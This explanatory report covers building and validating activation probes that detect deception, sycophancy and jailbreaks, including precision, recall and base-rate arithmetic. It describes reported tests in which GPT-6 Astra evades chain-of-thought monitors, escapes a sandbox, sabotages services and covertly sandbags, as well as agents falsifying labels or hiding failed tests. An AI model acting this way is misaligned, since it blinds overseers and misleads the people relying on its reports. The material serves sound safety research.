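# Activation probes for deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks in frontier AI models: how to build, validate and use them

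## Activation probes and the limits of reading a model's text

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores the numbers a language model computes while processing text for a property, such as lying. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, record the model's internal numbers on each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. Companies already use probes on their most capable systems. OpenAI runs them as the first of four screening layers over its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line), according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

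The obvious alternative to probing a model's activations is to read what the model writes. A monitor is called black-box if it sees only the model's text and actions, and white-box if it reads the internal states. Black-box monitoring needs no access to the model's internals, and its evidence is in ordinary language. It became much more informative once developers began training models to write out their reasoning before answering. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model had become harder to monitor this way, which is a large part of the case for white-box monitoring.

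### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer applies its own mathematical operations to the previous layer's output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that a modern frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, probably has around 100 layers. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

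At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. A person learns nothing from looking at these lists, and even a 200-token paragraph produces 20,000 of them in a model with 100 layers.

The most common kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Imagine a model whose activations had only three numbers, and a probe for lying with the weights 2, −1 and 0. On the activation (0.9, 0.2, 5.0) the weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.6. On (0.1, 0.8, 5.0) it is 0.2 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.6. The third number gets a weight of zero because it is the same in both cases and doesn't help to tell them apart. If lies reliably score above zero and honest statements below it, the probe can detect lying from the activations. Training a probe means finding the weights. The design of a transformer doesn't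 guarantee that good weights exist for a given property, so researchers have to check this for each property and each model.

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around this limit by writing intermediate results on a scratchpad and reading them back as input. This text is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

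An observer could therefore look at the final answer, the chain of thought or the computation inside the layers, and these do not always match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model the company released that September, describes a test in which Astra had to identify an official from his nickname, the "masked man on the white horse". Testers instructed it to think about anything else in its reasoning. The chain of thought described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug near a window, but the answer was correct, so the model had found it through computation that did not appear in the chain of thought.

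### Three failures to detect

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed, although the log it has just processed records two failures. This is a knowing falsehood, a statement the model makes while believing it false. "Believing" here means only that the model has the contrary information and uses it correctly in other contexts. Strategic deception also requires that the model is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome, such as getting its code accepted. The wording of the test report would be the same whether it was strategic deception or only a knowing falsehood.

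Sycophancy is when a model agrees with or flatters a user instead of saying what it would otherwise say is true. For example, a model may answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but agree when a user says the capital is Sydney and asks for confirmation.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The request is often disguised. For example, a user might ask for a thriller scene in which a chemist talks an apprentice through making a nerve agent, quantities included. A model may comply without saying anything false or flattering anyone, so there is no reason to expect a probe for lying to detect the jailbreak.

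### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose that a monitor checks 10,000 reports from a coding agent, and that 100 of them are lies.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest reports | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

A monitor that checks 100 real cases and 9,900 harmless ones might flag 90 of the real cases and 198 of the harmless ones. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real cases it flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of harmless cases not flagged, here (90% + 98%) / 2 = 94%, where guessing would give 50%. More than two-thirds of the cases this monitor flags are therefore harmless, despite its balanced accuracy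 of 94%.

All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags a larger number of honest reports. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI uses probes in its first screening layer to catch as many risks as possible, even if they also raise false alarms.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest reports score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs of a lie and an honest report, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but users of the probe still have to choose it.

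OpenAI summarises its own monitoring tests with another metric, g-mean². *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, defines it as the true-positive rate times the true-negative rate. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true-negative rate is zero. The rates in the table above give 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88.

### Why text has become a weaker source

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues recommended investing in monitors that read the chain of thought, but warned that these monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use them might be fragile.

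In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These low rates may exaggerate how often the models' written reasoning is unfaithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, and that for some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint.

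As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot control its chain of thought on request presumably cannot keep signs of misbehavior out of it to evade a monitor either.

Astra controls its written reasoning much better than its predecessors did, which removes much of that reassurance. OpenAI tests this control by giving a model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own version of the test and measured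 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, with control weakening as the reasoning got longer.

Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol. UK AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems that each model could solve half the time without written reasoning, expressed as a time horizon. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

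OpenAI tested how this affects monitoring under two conditions. In the non-adversarial tests, nobody prompted Astra to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability was lower than Sol's at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra writes shorter chains and more often writes an empty one. At equal lengths the gap narrowed but did not close everywhere. On one set of health questions, a cue inserted by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the cue.

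Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but part of that difference is not reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra therefore counted as more monitorable because it hid the leak less well.

In the adversarial tests OpenAI instructed the model to misbehave, and in most of them to evade the monitor as well.

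| What OpenAI had Astra do | Monitor that reads only the chain of thought | Monitor that also sees actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target after a notice that a monitor reads its reasoning | Recall well below the 100% without the notice | Recall 100% |
| Escape a sandbox and disable a test monitor unnoticed | Astra evades it, especially at low reasoning effort | No successful evasion |
| Sabotage OpenAI services during ordinary coding work | Astra evades it substantially better than Sol | Evasion close to zero against a monitor built for high recall |
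| Fail questions on dangerous knowledge on purpose and hide it | Recall below 11% (Sol: nearly 100%) | Recall close to zero for both models |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose and hide it | Recall 0% | Recall 2.1% |

The results in the right-hand column differ sharply between sandbagging and attacks or escapes. Attacks and escapes leave incriminating actions, so a monitor that sees those actions hardly needs the reasoning. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, leaves only a wrong answer that looks just like an honest mistake. The useful evidence of sandbagging was in the chain of thought, and Astra could keep that evidence out when told to. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". (The full-record figures in the last two rows come from the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, not from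 a monitor built to find sandbagging.) A probe would have to detect covert sandbagging from the model's computation, since any difference between a deliberate failure and an honest one would be there.

This evidence concerns what Astra can do when instructed. The first row of the table is a partial exception, because OpenAI told Astra to attack the target but did not tell it to hide. The notice about the monitor was enough to make Astra write much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts had no chain of thought.

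OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, stresses that the evasion findings come largely from such instructed tests, and states that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The main evidence for this claim is a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour a user would strongly object to. That is a real difference, but a model that is harder to monitor could be flagged less often for the same behaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with the limits of monitoring.

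Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples, and Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against alignment. The 50.6% figure would also miss any samples in which Astra was aware of a test but did not mention it.

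The decline has continued since. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which reports that the new Astra is better than the old one at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The new models are also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work, much like the coding agent with its two failed tests.

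### The reported loop inside Astra

One possible cause is Astra's design. *The Information* reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had built part of the model with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an ordinary transformer sends a token through each layer once, while a looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output straight back in without writing any text between passes. The model gets more computation out of the same layers, but nobody can read the intermediate results.

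It is unclear how much of this applies to Astra. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still wrote of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Astra does still write a chain of thought, since OpenAI's tests measure it. Several experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which competitors could take further.

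In the September system card, OpenAI denies that architecture explains Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It is also "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it in training. It had not yet found the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control, and that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain. This is compatible with the September denial, which covers only a model's control over its written reasoning and not its ability to reason without writing. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

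In principle, looping is less of an obstacle for a probe than for a text monitor, because each pass through the block produces activations even though it produces no text. Experiments would need to show whether a probe fitted on one pass works on the next.

### What written reasoning still offers

The chain of thought is still useful evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In the non-adversarial tests of Astra, monitors that saw reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Models also still have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while it wrote software, a monitor with the full record detected the side task every time. After OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging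 Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the chains of thought to work out what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn.

However, giving a monitor more text does not always help. Exame reports a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, used as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When the monitor also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. The result is hard to assess because OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation. A plausible written excuse may have misled the monitor, or two models from the same family may tend to miss the same violations.

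Unlike a chain of thought, which can include a plan, a target and a reason, a probe returns just a number. That number is only as meaningful as the labels used to train the probe. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, and a test set built the same way will not reveal the mistake. Even a well-made probe shows only that an activation resembles those that researchers labelled as lies. It does not put the thought into words, as natural language autoencoders are meant to do. Flagged activity therefore still needs investigation. In OpenAI's monitoring system, as NDTV Profit describes it, a second model investigates by reading the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use.

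## What a monitor must answer in deployment, and how few errors it may make

How accurate a probe must be depends on what the developer does with its score, so it makes sense to decide that before collecting training examples. OpenAI can tolerate false alarms from its first-layer probes because a flag only sends an agent's activity to a second model for review. If a flag cut off a customer's answer instead, the same number of false alarms would make the product unusable.

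### Five questions to settle before building

The developer first has to specify which property the probe should detect. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to tell customers that a recalled heater is safe, and the chatbot does. That exchange contains an instruction to deceive, a statement that contradicts what the model believes, and a harmful answer. A probe trained on such exchanges could learn to detect any of these, but they don't always occur together. A chatbot may receive the shop's instruction and refuse it, the coding agent that hid its two failed tests lied without being told to, and a jailbroken model may give harmful answers that are entirely true.

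"Deception" alone is too vague a target for a monitor. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice probably resembles the opossum, in that it has learned a response to a trigger and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Such a reflex may have little in common internally with a bluff, so a detector that works on one could fail on the other.

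Smith and colleagues want to detect only strategic deception, like the poker player's. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of UK AISI count every knowing falsehood as a lie, whether or not it is strategic. By that definition, the Alice model lies only if it gives the wrong answers while still believing the right ones. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain, Arora and colleagues (2026) advise developers to train specialised probes for particular threats instead of looking for a universal deception detector.

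The property may also belong to the user or to the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that score a user's prompt for an attempted cyberattack, regardless of Gemini's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that scores the whole exchange, because some attackers get the model to answer in a code that looks harmless when read without the question. It is easy to build a sycophancy probe that detects a property of the user instead of the model. If all the sycophantic training examples contain a user's opinion and none of the honest ones do, the probe can score well just by detecting the opinion.

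A probe can produce its score before, during or after the model's output. Before the output, the probe has only the prompt as evidence, but the developer can still prevent the entire answer. During generation, the developer can stop an answer partway, but the probe has to score each passage without the text that follows it. After the output, the probe has the most evidence, and the developer can add a follow-up question such as "did you lie in the last message?" and score the reply, but a harmful answer may already have reached the user. The text-based monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents reviewed their work after it was done. IT Brief Australia reports that lower latency could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

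The developer also has to decide what an alarm triggers, because this determines how precise the alarms have to be. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gives a formula for the break-even point. Each alarm in that study inserted a low-confidence tag into a model's reasoning, which could rescue flawed reasoning but could also derail correct reasoning. More generally, let G be the gain from acting on a real case and C the loss from acting on a false alarm. At precision P, the expected gain per alarm is P × G − (1 − P) × C, which is positive when P is greater than C / (G + C).

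Suppose, for illustration, that each alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes to check, and the developer would spend a thousand times that long to find one real case. Reviewing alarms is then worthwhile if precision is above about 0.1%. If each alarm instead leads to a customer's request being refused, and the developer would accept at most nine wrongful refusals to stop one real case, precision must be at least 10%.

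Finally, the developer must decide what to conclude when there is no alarm. For a jailbreak filter, this is perhaps very little, since the answer goes out and nobody relies on the absence of an alarm afterwards. But an auditor who asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, and gets a denial with no alarm, may want to treat that absence as evidence that the denial is true.

One reasonable set of answers for the three failures is as follows.

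| | Lying and strategic deception | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which property? | The model contradicts its own belief; for strategic deception, it also does so to mislead someone. An instruction to deceive is not enough. | The model gives up what it would otherwise say is true in order to agree or flatter. A user's stated opinion is not enough. | The exchange contains help that developers trained the model to refuse. |
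| User or model? | Model | Model, in response to the user | User for the attempt, model for the compliance |
| When? | After a statement, but before any risky action that relies on it | Usually after the answer | On the prompt, then during the answer |
| What does an alarm trigger? | An investigation, and a hold on risky actions | A second answer to the same question without the user's opinion | A stronger check, then a refusal |
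| What may silence show? | Little, unless tests have established high recall on lies of that kind | A low rate of sycophancy, if behavioural tests agree | No resemblance to known attacks; a new attack may still pass |

A sycophancy monitor can meet a lower standard because developers can also detect sycophancy by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and comparing the replies. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from their target because developers can measure it from behaviour and adjust ordinary training to reduce it, whereas a strategically deceptive model might try to subvert the measurement. A sycophancy probe is still useful if it takes less compute or time than asking twice.

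### Concrete uses of a lie detector

Cleo Nardo, Avi Parrack and a co-author who writes as jordinne published a list of 18 applications of deception probes in 2025. Researchers have since cited the list for uses in safety evaluations, deployment, training, audits and investigations of past behaviour. How many errors are acceptable differs a good deal between these uses.

In a safety evaluation, a lie detector could show whether a model's good behaviour is sincere. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI describes how a misaligned model could deceive its evaluators, be deployed and then do harm, for instance by poisoning the training data of its successors. If a detector caught the deception during the evaluation, developers could learn from the failure, change the training and try again, as in ordinary engineering.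 An evaluation also covers far fewer exchanges than live traffic, so people can investigate each alarm.

A detector in deployment has to handle much more traffic. FAR.AI sees a role for it as an extra layer of protection around models that developers do not fully trust, but considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone. Conditions are more favourable in an investigation after an incident, because investigators already have reason to suspect the records they are scoring, so a larger share of them are real cases.

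FAR.AI also proposes a more speculative use, in which a developer would ask the model whether it believes its answers were what a fully informed user would expect, insert "yes" as the model's reply, and check whether the probe registers that reply as a lie. If this worked, developers could use it for supervising training as well as monitoring. FAR.AI calls it an open question whether lie detectors work on words that the model did not choose.

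Outside researchers don't know which of these uses to design for. FAR.AI asks AI companies to disclose whether latency, accuracy or the false-positive rate matters most to them when they put a detector into their training process.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues divide the uses of lie detectors by how strong the evidence must be. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and moderate accuracy is enough. It may even detect something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, because auditors will combine it with other evidence. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, even if the model is dishonest. For example, a developer could claim that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, and rest part of a safety argument on that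 claim.

One argument for the weak hope is that auditing is meant to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it. If asked about the goal, it would sincerely deny having it, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial. Auditors therefore have to search for harmful goals directly, even if they have a lie detector. The weak hope is also easier to test, because researchers need to show only that a model misbehaves, not that it believes something that contradicts what it says.

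The case for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals. To pursue a plan across many separate conversations without getting caught, a model probably needs to keep track of what it is trying to do. Investigators could then learn more from evidence about its beliefs than from a small sample of its actions. If an agent deletes a security log once, they may not be able to tell whether this was a mistake that is unlikely to recur. If they know the agent was trying to avoid oversight, they should expect further attempts. Cooney and colleagues concentrate on the strong hope, partly because progress towards it would also serve the weak hope.

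These arguments concern different models. A lie detector is meant for a model that conceals a harmful goal it is aware of. It adds little if the model is unaware of the goal, in which case developers need to search the model's behaviour. Developers do not know in advance which kind of model they have, so they need both tools.

The two hopes also require different tests. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, propose judging a probe by how much it improves on a monitor that reads only text. This test suits the weak hope, because a mediocre probe that catches lies the text monitor misses may be worth more than an accurate probe that catches only the lies the text monitor already catches.

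For the strong hope, the important number is the share of lies that pass without an alarm. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal and would lie about it. The auditor asks, the model denies it, and a probe with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate stays silent. The chance that the model is lying is now

0.50 × 0.25 / (0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.99) = 20%.

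The probe not firing is evidence against a lie, but it is far too weak to support the 95% claim. The probe would need about 95% recall to lower the chance of a lie to 5% from the same starting point. If the auditor had initially put the chance of a lie at 20%, the probe would need about 79% recall. Asking the question in twenty different ways would help less than it seems to, because a probe that misses a lie once will probably miss it again.

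That recall also has to hold for the model under audit, but developers' existing scores come from other situations. Cooney and colleagues note that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and make its lies easier to detect there than in deployment. The researchers who build the test models also have far less computing power and data than the companies that train frontier models, so their test lies may be easier to detect than the lies that matter in deployment. Even on lies that the researchers had prompted, the best detector of its type reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well beyond current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible.

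### What rare cases do to precision

In the example of the coding agent's reports, where one in 100 was a lie, precision was about 31%. Serious cases may be far rarer than that in deployment. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate precision for any share of real cases with the following formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, also uses:

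precision = (share of real cases × recall) / (share of real cases × recall + share of harmless cases × false-positive rate).

In an illustrative service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 are real cases. A monitor with 75% recall catches 75 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 75 of its 10,074 alarms are real, a precision of 0.74%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours.

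| Illustrative monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 75 | 9,999 | 0.74% |
| 75% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 75 | about 1,000 | 7.0% |
| 75% recall, 0.0075% false-positive rate | 75 | about 75 | 50% |
| First monitor plus a second check | about 68 | about 100 | 40% |

The rates in the first row are close to those reported for a well-known probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat, but still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. The paper described setting the threshold from one score per response, but Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set it from individual token scores pooled across all responses. When they used the method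 described in the paper, recall in their replication was 73.2%. On the illustrative service, raising recall from 73% to 99% would hardly improve precision, which would stay below 1% because the false-positive rate is too high.

Before any alarm, the odds that an exchange is a real case are about 1 to 10,000. An alarm multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.75 / 0.01 = 75, so they rise to 75 to 10,000. The ratio would have to be about 10,000 for half of all alarms to be real cases. Perfect recall would raise it only from 75 to 100, while a hundredfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to 7,500.

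The simplest way to cut false alarms is to set a stricter threshold, but this also lowers recall. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measures the drop for a guard model, a language model that classifies exchanges as safe or unsafe. Its average recall was 44.1% at a 2% false-positive rate, 38.8% at 1% and 33.7% at 0.5%. On the illustrative service, lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise precision from 0.22% to 0.67%, but the monitor would miss about ten more of every hundred real cases. Precision would still be far too low, and thresholds a hundred times stricter would reduce recall further.

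The alternative is a second check on everything the first monitor flags. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 68 true and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises to about 40%, and the reviewers' work falls from 1,680 hours to about 28. Overall recall drops from 75% to 67.5%, because the second check discards some true alarms and cannot recover cases the first monitor missed. Anthropic's jailbreak defence works this way. In the test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%.

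The 40% figure holds only if the second check performs this well on exchanges that the first monitor has flagged, where harmless exchanges are more likely to resemble harmful ones. A novelist's poisoning scene, for example, may trigger the first monitor because it looks like a real request for help with poisoning, and may trigger the second check for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of the first monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain and precision would be only 6%. Developers should therefore measure the second check on exchanges that the first monitor has flagged rather than on a random sample of traffic.

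Published evaluations often don't show how detectors perform when the cases they target are rare. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for misbehaving agents, including agents hijacked by instructions an attacker planted in, for example, a web page or an email. In test sets with both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

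The three researchers then tested detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls rather than its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. The best lie detection technique in a 2025 comparison by Anthropic had almost the same average AUROC, 0.88, and Anthropic left open whether such techniques are strong enough for practical use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in precision at the threshold used in deployment, so developers need to look at recall and false alarms at that threshold.

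### How much a clean test can prove

A developer who needs a false-positive rate near 0.0075% has to show that the monitor achieves it. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 40,000 independent harmless exchanges without a false alarm. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n exchanges is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n. A test on 30,000 exchanges with no false alarms therefore gives a bound of about 0.01%, which is still too high. A single false alarm in that test would raise the bound to about 0.016%.

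The same reasoning applies to recall, but the samples are much smaller. If a monitor catches 20 of 20 real cases, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall is about 86%, the value of r for which r²⁰ = 0.05. Bounds for other results are below.

| Real cases caught | Recall is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | about 54% |
| 20 of 20 | about 86% |
| 59 of 59 | about 95% |
| 299 of 299 | about 99% |

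An auditor who needed 95% recall to rule out a hidden goal would have to test the probe on at least 59 confirmed lies and find that it detected every one.

Even if a monitor catches all 20 real cases in testing and flags none of the 30,000 harmless ones, its precision remains in considerable doubt. Those results can't rule out a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. At those rates, the illustrative service would produce 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 46%. The monitor may be much better than this, but it would take more test cases to show it.

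### Why real performance is likely to be worse

These bounds assume that the test cases are independent random draws from the traffic the monitor will face. Tests of deception probes rarely come close to meeting this assumption.

Real cases are scarce, especially confirmed examples of a capable model strategically deceiving its developers, so researchers usually have to stage them. If all 20 test cases are lies that researchers prompted, the bound of 86% applies only to prompted lies, not to lies that arise some other way. Cases found in real use are biased towards misbehaviour that people notice. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief Australia. That is encouraging, but the employees could report only what they had noticed. Over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, the monitor raised about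 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. The lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor catches well-hidden misbehaviour, which the employees' reports cannot measure.

Many test cases are also near-copies of one another. Cooney and colleagues evaluated detectors on about 5,000 responses, roughly half of them lies, which they produced with only 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty. If a detector caught all 2,500 or so lies and the results were independent, the lower bound on its recall would be above 99.8%. But a detector might succeed or fail on a whole prompt at once, for example by missing every lie told in a role-play. In the extreme case there would be only 64 independent results, and the bound would fall to about 95%. The same applies to harmless cases. If 30,000 exchanges came from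 300 long conversations and the exchanges within each conversation always scored alike, a test without false alarms would bound the false-alarm rate at 1% instead of 0.01%. Tests usually fall between these extremes, so developers should report the number of separate prompts, users or conversations as well as the number of responses.

A probe's false-positive rate also depends on the mix of traffic, which changes over time. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.2% of very long ones. The rate was 6.7% for harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% for harmless multi-turn conversations about security. If a security firm signed up as a customer, the overall rate would rise even if the model and the probe stayed the same. Another probe design in the same study had a false-positive rate of 1.1% on short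 prompts and 82% on long ones. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and twenty-five times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions.

Abbasi and colleagues found the same dependence in their tool-call detector. With the attack rate held at 2%, changing the share of difficult harmless cases moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. Changing the data source reduced performance more. None of the detectors they trained on one collection of agent records ranked the records in another better than chance (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52), although one of those designs had reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection.

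Developers can check the false-positive rate on live traffic without labelling every exchange. In a shadow deployment, a monitor scores real traffic but does not act on the scores. Since false alarms are a subset of all alarms, and nearly all exchanges are harmless, the overall alarm rate is effectively a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their jailbreak system this way for a month to get the 0.05% figure. Repeating the measurement as customers and models change would reveal a rise in alarms. Recall can't be measured this way, because a missed case looks like any other exchange without an alarm. Developers can insert staged cases into the traffic and count how many the monitor catches, but although the surrounding traffic is real, the lies or attacks are still only those the testers thought of.

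## Building a probe: examples, layers, tokens and score

Once a developer knows what a monitor must detect and how many errors are acceptable, building the probe takes seven steps. The developer collects contrasting examples, chooses which tokens the probe will read, records the activations at those tokens, chooses a layer, fits a direction, combines the token scores into one score, and tests the probe on different data.

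### Contrasting examples and the tokens to read

The examples should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes with a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that places each fact from a list of true facts in two conversations. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) describes the assistant as honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact, and the researchers supplied the same unfinished reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They cut the last five words so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

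The probe reads only the unfinished reply, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in the Pluto example. If it also read the system prompt, it could separate the two conversations by the words "honest" and "deceptive". The reply is identical in both, so any difference in its activations must come from the system prompt. But as with any lie told on instruction, that difference may reflect only the instruction rather than deception.

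Which tokens a probe should read depends on where the property appears. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for high-stakes awareness, which detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as one about a dam that might fail. Stakes depend on the whole situation, so these probes read every word of the training messages. They skip the formatting tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends, which made up 53% of a training example and diluted the signal. The sycophancy probes read only the assistant's reply.

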